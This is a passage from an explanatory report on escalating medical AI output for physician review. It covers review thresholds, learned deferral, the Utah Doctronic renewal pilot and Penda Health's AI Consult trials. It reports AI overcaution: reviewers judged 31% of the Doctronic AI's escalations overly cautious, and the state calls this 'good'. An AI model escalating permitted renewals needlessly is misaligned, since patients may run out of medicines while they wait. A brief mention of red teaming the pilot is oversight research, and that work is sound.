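Outside emergencies, the decision to escalate comes down to whether a review is likely to prevent more harm than it costs. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation contains a serious error, *H* the harm if the error reaches the patient, *s* the share of such errors that a physician catches and corrects in time, and *C* the cost of a review. A review prevents *p* × *s* × *H* of harm on average, so the clinic should escalate when

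*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*).

Suppose missing an error is 50 times as bad as using a physician's time for one review, and physicians catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 0.025, so the clinic should escalate any recommendation with more than a 2.5% chance of being seriously wrong.

| Harm of a missed error | Share caught in time | Escalate when the chance of error exceeds |
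|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 25% |
| 500 | 80% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 20% | 10% |

The checker from the previous section raises 585 flags a month, of which 90 mark real errors, giving a PPV of 15%. Each review therefore prevents about 6 units of harm for 1 unit of cost, so on these numbers the reviews are clearly worthwhile despite the low PPV. Only about 0.1% of the 9,415 recommendations that the checker passes are seriously wrong, and reviewing all of them would cost far more than it saved. Reviewing the flags from the judge with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55% would not quite be worthwhile, because only 2.2% of them would be correct.

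Someone has to choose the numbers in the formula. If one unit is six minutes of a physician's time, then assigning 50 units of harm to a serious error equates that error with five hours of work. That is a value judgement, and a clinic should make it openly, with separate figures for a fatal allergic reaction and a missed statin. The units assigned to a review should include the harm that delay does to patients whose treatment was right. The formula also assumes that physicians never change a correct recommendation to a wrong one. If they did so for 2% of correct recommendations, with 10 units of harm each time, the threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 3%.

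The last row of the table shows the effect of slow review. If physicians review cases so late that they can prevent only 20% of the harmful errors, each review is worth a quarter as much.

### Models that learn when to hand over

In learned deferral, developers train a model to assign each case to either software or a clinician. The model refers cases that the clinician is likely to handle better than the AI. These are not always the cases where the AI is least certain, because a scan that is difficult for the AI may be just as difficult for the radiologist.

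*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) describes an early version for treatment. Its model could choose an antibiotic or leave the choice to the doctor. In training, leaving the choice to the doctor earned the reward for the doctor's choice plus a bonus. A larger bonus made the model hand over more cases, much as a lower review cost does in the formula above.

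The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023). It learns when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to rely on the usual clinical process, which in British breast screening is two readers, with arbitration if they disagree. On British screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers used stored scans and nobody's care depended on the result, so Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical.

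Most research on learned deferral uses simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists who worked both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A standard deferral model, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

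This gain is large, but it may not require a trained model. A version that was given only the finding in question, one of 14 such as an enlarged heart, did as well as the versions with more information. A short table of the best reader for each finding might therefore work equally well, and staff could inspect it. The researchers also pooled several radiologists' opinions into one, whereas a real case usually goes to one person. The new method also beat standard deferral on two larger datasets, but the researchers had to simulate the AI-guided readings for those.

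A model can also learn to wait for more information. The model in *DoC* (2026) follows an emergency conversation and, at each point, either commits to a diagnosis or waits. After 30% of the conversation, the model was right in 70% of 60 test cases, compared with 62% for a clinician who read the same text. By the end, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. The clinician rated the model's behaviour as helpful in 58% of cases and harmful in 33%, which is a high rate of harm even allowing for there being only one rater.

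Learned deferral is harder to set up for treatment advice because developers need many past cases in which they know both the right answer and what the clinic's physicians would have done. The training also becomes outdated when the staff or the AI changes. Most clinics would do better to start with the written triggers and a threshold.

### From the flag to a closed case

Once a case qualifies for review, the clinic has to set a deadline and specify what happens until then. The times in this table are illustrative.

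| Tier | Example | Physician responds within | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Sudden chest pain | Patient doesn't wait for a response | Assistant tells the patient to call an ambulance and alerts the physician |
| Urgent | Penicillin for an allergic patient | 15 minutes | Prescription on hold |
| Same day | Metformin with an eGFR of 24 | 4 hours | Prescription on hold |
| Routine | A statin that the assistant never suggested | 5 working days | Current treatment continues |

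Hospitals already use tiers like these for patients who are getting worse. In Britain, nurses combine measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into the National Early Warning Score. A patient who scores 5 or 6 should get an urgent review by a ward clinician, and one who scores 7 or more should get an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The score determines how fast someone must come and how senior they must be, so a nurse doesn't have to argue for help.

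Critical laboratory results are an even closer parallel. When a laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level, a staff member phones the patient's clinician, who reads the result back. The laboratory records who took the call and when. Sending the result to the electronic record isn't enough, because it may go unread for hours.

AI output can also go unread. In the Boston study, the clinic sent each patient's AMIE conversation and a summary to the clinician before the appointment, but in 16 of 60 survey responses (27%), clinicians said they had no chance to read either. An escalation therefore needs a named recipient from a duty rota and a button to accept the case. The software should treat the case as undelivered until the recipient presses the button.

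For the man with an eGFR of 24, the physician on duty should see the flag, the evidence behind it, his current medicines and a link to the full record, since a summary may leave out a fact she needs. She can approve the prescription, change it or contact the patient. If she approves it, she records why, so that staff can later tell justified deviations from false flags.

Meanwhile, the patient needs a message that gives a time for the doctor's reply, such as "A doctor is checking this prescription and will contact you by 2 pm. Please do not start the tablets before then." The message should also list the symptoms that mean he shouldn't wait. Without a time, he can't tell whether six hours of silence is normal.

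If the physician has not accepted the case by a set time, the software should call a second clinician, and then a manager who can find one. The limit might be an hour for a same-day case and five minutes for an urgent one. Each tier needs a safe default if nobody answers. For example, the metformin can stay on hold overnight. A patient with a serious infection can't go without an antibiotic, so if nobody has replaced the penicillin by the deadline, the software should message her to go to urgent care.

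The case closes when the patient has received the corrected treatment, not when the physician decides on it. The record should therefore also show when someone reached the patient. This is more important for outpatient services than for hospital wards, because a patient at home may not answer the phone, while a nurse can walk to a bedside.

### When the queue grows

The estimate in the previous section was three minutes to judge a flag. If the physician also has to correct the treatment, contact the patient and record the outcome, six minutes is more realistic. The 585 monthly flags then take 3,510 minutes, or about 58 physician hours.

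Better AI drafts may not much reduce the time physicians spend on review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports and changed only about 8% of the content, but they saved no time overall because they still had to verify everything.

Suppose the clinic can spare only 50 hours a month. Its physicians review 500 flags each month and leave 85 unreviewed. After three months the backlog is 255, and at 25 reviews per working day, a new flag waits about ten working days. If the physicians review flags in order of arrival, an urgent flag waits as long as the rest. The allergic patient's penicillin would stay on hold for two weeks while her infection went untreated. If the software had let the prescription through, the review would come long after any reaction.

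Queues form even when physicians have enough hours on average, because flags arrive unevenly. In the table's example, several clinics pool their flags, one in ten of which is urgent, and one physician does nothing but review them, at an average of ten an hour. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which flags arrive at random and review times vary.

| Flags per hour | Average wait in order of arrival | Urgent flags, if reviewed first | Other flags |
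|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 6 minutes | 126 minutes |

When flags increase from 8 an hour to 9.5, a rise of less than a fifth, the average wait becomes almost five times as long. Reviewing urgent flags first protects them from almost all of this delay and adds only a few minutes to the other waits. However, this ordering depends on the software assigning the right tier. An urgent case labeled as routine waits longer than it would with no tiers at all, so a flag should move up a tier when it has waited too long.

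Even if it reviews urgent flags first, the clinic with 50 physician hours a month still has to leave 85 flags unreviewed, and these should be the ones where a review would prevent the least harm. When hours are scarce, each review uses time that another case could have had, so the threshold for review has to be higher. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* likewise argues that the threshold for skin cancer software has to reflect how many dermatologists are available, as well as the urgency of the case and the consequences of each kind of error.

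If even the least valuable reviews are clearly worth the time they take, the clinic needs more reviewers or a better checker. A pharmacist could take many of the routine flags about medicines. Raising the checker's specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the flags to 189 and the work to about 19 hours. If the clinic can do neither, it should restrict the assistant to fewer kinds of cases, because a growing backlog means the clinic no longer has the oversight it planned.

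### Reviewing every plan before the patient sees it

A clinic can avoid choosing which cases go to a physician by having a physician approve all of them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that works this way. It interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second AI component screens every message for such advice. After the interview, AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The physician sees both next to the full transcript, can edit them, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

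Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE interviewed them, as did a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same restrictions. The experienced physicians who reviewed the cases did not know whether a person or AMIE had done the interview. They sent AMIE's message in 93% of cases, sometimes after editing it, though their edits rarely improved the diagnosis. Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

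A physician who reads only the transcript can't see symptoms that the interview never covered. Each scenario had ten red-flag symptoms to ask about. AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. AMIE's notes also sometimes omitted that the patient might need more urgent care, and adding this was a common edit for all three groups.

In the Boston study, AMIE talked with real patients under a different form of supervision. A physician watched each of the 100 completed conversations live over a video call and could interrupt for four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or the patient's wish to stop. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. AMIE's list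 of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases.

This is encouraging, but clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence about how AMIE would handle an emergency. With only 100 conversations, the true rate could also be up to about 3 or 4 stops per hundred, even though none occurred. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which makes sense in a first trial but would save little time in routine care.

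Whether a physician should review everything depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the hypothetical service, reviewing all 10,000 recommendations at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month. With serious errors in 1% of them, each review would prevent only 0.4 units of harm for 1 unit of cost. The case for reviewing every new diagnosis is stronger. In the simulated consultations, AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 18% of cases. Even if only one in five of those mistakes were serious, the serious error rate would be 3.6%, above the 2.5% threshold at which the harm prevented equals the cost of review.

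## Escalation in practice: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering questions from an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York company. The pilot began with a physician approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and the plan is to drop that step as evidence accumulates. The state has published the contract and some early results, so outsiders can examine the escalation rules and the evidence for relaxing them.

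### What the agreement allows

State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the waiver. It can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. The last signature is dated 24 October 2025, and the term is 12 months.

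Doctronic's software is allowed to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including vitamins, antihistamines, antidepressants, blood thinners and metformin. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

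Each renewal lists a physician as the prescriber. The licensing agency agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being named on renewals that the AI authorised, but patients can still sue.

In its proposal, which forms part of the contract, Doctronic argues that renewals are a good place to start because they take up a lot of doctors' time and follow a routine. It also says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Its main evidence that the AI is accurate is a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders are among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, so most of the evidence for renewals has to come from the pilot.

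### From the request to the pharmacy

Before the software discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient that it is generative AI, how Doctronic will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient then proves their identity through an outside service and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software reads the name, drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

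If the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. This is not an escalation, because no clinician learns that the patient may soon run out of a blood thinner.

After these checks, the software interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

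Suppose the man with an eGFR of 24 already takes metformin and requests another 90-day supply. The agreement requires the software to ask whether he has had the appropriate blood tests, but not to obtain the results. He may truthfully answer that he had a test in the spring and nobody called him about it. The metformin rule described earlier would return "cannot judge" here, but the agreement does not specify whether Doctronic's software must do the same.

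### The escalation rules

Part 3B of the proposal sets out the escalation rules. The software must refer a case to a physician when its complexity exceeds preset safety thresholds, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also escalate a renewal. They can see that it came from an AI system, and they have a direct line to Doctronic's physicians. This is a useful extra check because the pharmacist doesn't work for Doctronic and may know the patient.

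These triggers include most of those in the previous section, but the agreement does not give values for its safety thresholds. It provides for "immediate physician attention" in urgent cases, but sets no deadline for other cases and does not specify what happens if a physician fails to respond. A three-day wait could leave a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, unprotected against a stroke, though it would hardly matter for an antihistamine.

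Doctronic also promises to have an LLM judge review every patient interaction and to use other software to look for dangerous drug interactions and departures from medical guidelines. The agreement sets no accuracy requirement for any of these tools, and the figures that Doctronic must report each month do not include the tools' flags.

### Three phases of physician review

Part 3C reduces physician review in stages. The table gives the terms as signed.

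| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

News reports differ on how to count the 250. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the number applied to each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) described it as the first 250 patients. The signed agreement supports the second reading, since it counts patients overall and does not mention drug classes.

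The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, phase 1 will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions.

The new rule is much safer for less common drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that includes blood thinners. If that class made up 4% of renewals, the first 250 would include about ten from it. Under the old rule, the software could then have begun renewing blood thinners without prior review, based on those ten cases.

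Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The state's published list of changes to the agreement does not mention this requirement, so it presumably still applies.

The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office therefore has to judge whether the results are good enough.

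Doctronic sends the office a monthly report, which must give the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the AI. The report must also include excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with patients' names removed, and information about complaints. Doctronic draws the sample itself, and the agreement does not specify its size.

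The company must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", though the agreement sets no deadline. Patients can complain directly to the state, which gives the office a source of information that the company does not control, but both harm reports and complaints come only after a problem has occurred.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewers, who were Doctronic's own physicians, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. Including renewals approved by the second physician, the approval rate was 97%. Reviewers considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

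Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and gives only percentages. The table therefore applies them to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| Outcome per 1,000 requests | First reviewer only | Approval by either reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, physician agrees | 655 | 698 |
| AI recommends renewal, physician does not agree | 65 | 22 |
| AI escalates, physician agrees | 193 | 193 |
| AI escalates, physician finds it overly cautious | 87 | 87 |

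If the physicians were right, 258 of these requests needed more attention by the first reviewer's standard, and the AI escalated 193 (75%) of them. By the more lenient standard, it escalated 90% of the requests that needed more attention. The headline figures of 91% and 97% are higher partly because most requests are routine. Software that approved every request would have matched the physicians in 74% to 79% of cases, assuming the physicians would have renewed the prescriptions whose escalation they considered overly cautious.

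The 97% figure also favors the AI because only the disagreements went to a second physician. A second physician might have rejected some of the renewals that the first reviewer approved. If both physicians had to approve each renewal, the figure could not exceed 91%.

The state's best defence of these figures, given in its *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board, is that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians often differ about whether to ask one more question, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to match all of them. But similar rates of disagreement can hide different kinds of mistakes. An AI that misses a dangerous drug interaction could do far more harm than a cautious physician who wants a recent blood pressure reading.

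The severity of the disagreements therefore matters more than their number. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. This is reassuring, although the analysis came from Doctronic.

The results provide little evidence about rare harm. If they covered 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if none of those had harmed anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1.7%. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the time of its update, but a physician had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the safety of the AI and the physician together. The reviewers also saw only what the AI had gathered, so they could agree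 with it even if the patient had forgotten to mention a drug.

The state and the company view the unnecessary escalations differently. The state's slides describe the system's overcaution as "good". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients, who may run out of tablets while waiting for a needless review. Doctronic also has a financial reason to escalate less. According to Medical Economics, a renewal costs $4 and patients get a free video visit if the AI doesn't clear their request. The proposal gives the usual price of a visit as $39. But a system tuned to escalate less will probably also miss more cases that need a physician, and results from the old settings can't show how many.

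### The dispute

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live, and objected to software authorising renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. According to Medical Economics (2026), they warned that automated refills bypass critical safeguards.

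The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), which includes the AI office, refused the next day. It said a licensed physician was reviewing every phase 1 renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and it promised to involve the board more in vetting pilots. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, said in a statement published by News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed, with safeguards and physician participation.

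The state's reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main concern, because the agreement is meant to test renewals that no physician sees beforehand. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members now comment on new proposals before the state approves them.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently, and urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The first results support this argument because they measure whether Doctronic's physicians accepted a recommendation, not what happened to the patients afterwards. The office acknowledged in its early update that it did not yet have robust evidence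 of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

Users may also misuse the service deliberately. An outside team carried out red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and found potential vulnerabilities that the office described only in general terms. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Distinguishing typical from hostile users is reasonable when assessing accidental errors, but it is less reassuring for a service that anyone with a verified account can use from home, since some people will lie to get a drug they should not have.

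In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's record from a traditional, in-person provider. With access, the software could find the metformin patient's eGFR of 24. Without it, the software could miss the problem, and his regular doctor may not catch it either. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that Doctronic does not alert primary care doctors to renewals, although the data goes to Surescripts.

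Many doctors, however, already renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, and not all of them have the full record. The memorandum therefore compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Requiring full records could also exclude patients without a regular doctor, who are among the people the pilot is meant to help.

Setting requirements drug by drug could settle much of this disagreement. Renewing an antihistamine rarely requires a laboratory result, but renewing metformin does, and so does renewing spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug on the list that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The state could require a recent result for such drugs and allow renewals of the others without one. Its slides for the medical board list improved requirements for record access and continuity of care but give no details.

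The state has also removed two drugs from the list. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

### The pilot's status and the newer agreements

The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months. The state's FAQ, which also covers pilots announced in October 2026, explains how a group of medicines can move to phase 2 but does not name any that has. The initial term ran until October 2026. According to the FAQ, the pilot does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it.

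The office has also started an independent evaluation of the pilot, including outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. This should address one of the main weaknesses of the first results, which is that the company's own physicians produced them.

On 5 October the state announced more medical pilots and outside evaluators. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new programmes, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that they could eventually run without human review. The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*,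 2026). More may follow, because the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals.

The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI, made by Nolla Health, diagnoses the patient and writes the first prescription. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The software may prescribe only certain creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and triggers a return to full physician review.

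Some of the newer agreements also set numerical thresholds. The figures for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, come from the Utah Department of Commerce.

| Pilot | Task | Agreement with physicians required for lighter review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing common long-term medicines | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric medicines | Over 98%, later over 99% |
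| Nolla Health | Diagnosing and treating mild acne | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The pilots involve different drugs and risks, so their thresholds need not be the same. But Doctronic's 91% agreement with first reviewers would miss both numerical thresholds, while its 97% figure would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. A threshold therefore means little unless the pilot agreement also specifies how many physicians review each case and what happens when they disagree.

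## What clinicians do with alerts and escalated cases

Utah's agreement rates use the reviewing physician as the standard for judging the AI. But physicians sometimes dismiss a correct warning or accept wrong advice, and in either case escalation doesn't help the patient. The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to an AI checker in live care comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

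### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

At Penda, the AI checks the work of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and usually see patients without a doctor. The officers write the notes and choose the diagnosis and treatment. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave the plan unchanged.

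In the hypothetical service, the AI writes the plan and a physician decides what to do about the flag. Much of the Kenyan evidence still applies, because in both settings a busy clinician sees an automated warning about a treatment plan, and the warning helps only if she reads it, judges it correctly and acts. The settings differ in two main ways. A clinical officer in Kenya has examined the patient and may want to defend her own plan, whereas a physician reviewing the AI's plan has no stake in it but knows only what is on the screen. Errors are also far more common at Penda than the 1% assumed for the service, so a larger share of Penda's alerts should mark real problems.

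*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 officers who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it. The paper reports 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, though its two groups add up to 39,579. 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which group each came from.

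After a one-month introductory period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, by the panel's standard, fell from about 57% to 49%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed little on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22). Random disagreement like this usually hides a difference rather than creating one. A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the notes of officers using it were about a fifth longer than those of the other group.

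### The red alerts that officers left unresolved

Penda measured whether officers acted on alerts mainly by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of any part of the record was red. The tool also ran for officers who could not see it, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. The rate was at first 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were barely changing what officers did. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound.

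Timing was one reason. In early tests, the tool ran only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. After the launch, heavy use slowed the tool's responses, and some officers were still writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines. The tool had also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history.

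Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds, and its clinical team relaxed the threshold for missing history. Managers coached officers to write notes during the visit, and a respected colleague in each clinic showed others how to use the tool. Each officer also received her own left-in-red rate and her ranking among her peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. Among the least responsive tenth of officers, it rose again towards the end. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda made these changes at around the same time, so the study cannot show which of them mattered most.

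An officer can also turn a red verdict green by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment, so a clinic that ranks staff on this measure should check the care as well. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment verdict was red and 34% of those where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green verdict did not justify skipping further checks.

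An infant may have died because alerts went unheeded. The child had vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and before the death the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when the alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

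Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group but only 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If patients at some clinics are sicker or more likely to return, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the tool's effect. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

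| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so that a few officers with unusually many failures do not dominate the result.

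The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

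### Why better plans did not lead to better outcomes

The officers' notes did improve. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to agree that the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71) were appropriate when the officer had the tool.

One reason this did not show up in patients' health is the size of the trial. The researchers designed it to detect a very large effect, a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

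Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. About 60% had a feverish or infectious illness, and many common conditions clear up without much treatment, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). For slower diseases such as high blood pressure, 14 days is too short to see the benefit of a better plan.

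Some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The researchers found little sign of a gain when they examined specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the control group received the right treatment, which could mean withholding antibiotics. These groups were small, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The outcome measure may also count some good decisions as failures. In the 2025 study, 12% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 8% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. If so, an officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic could make a return visit more likely, and the trial counted a return with unresolved symptoms as a treatment failure.

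Officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, neutral in 4%, and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have come from officers who followed at least some of it. They followed it fully in 195 cases, which leaves at least 289 unjustified decisions by officers who followed it in part, more than either of the other groups could have made. An officer might, for example, order the suggested test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic. Software that records an alert only as "accepted" or "overridden" would miss these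 partial responses.

The 92% figure differs from the checker's PPV because advice can be safe without being needed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations help her about half the time and are rarely wrong. The 71.6% figure may be too high because the reviewers worked from records, and an officer may have had a good reason she did not write down.

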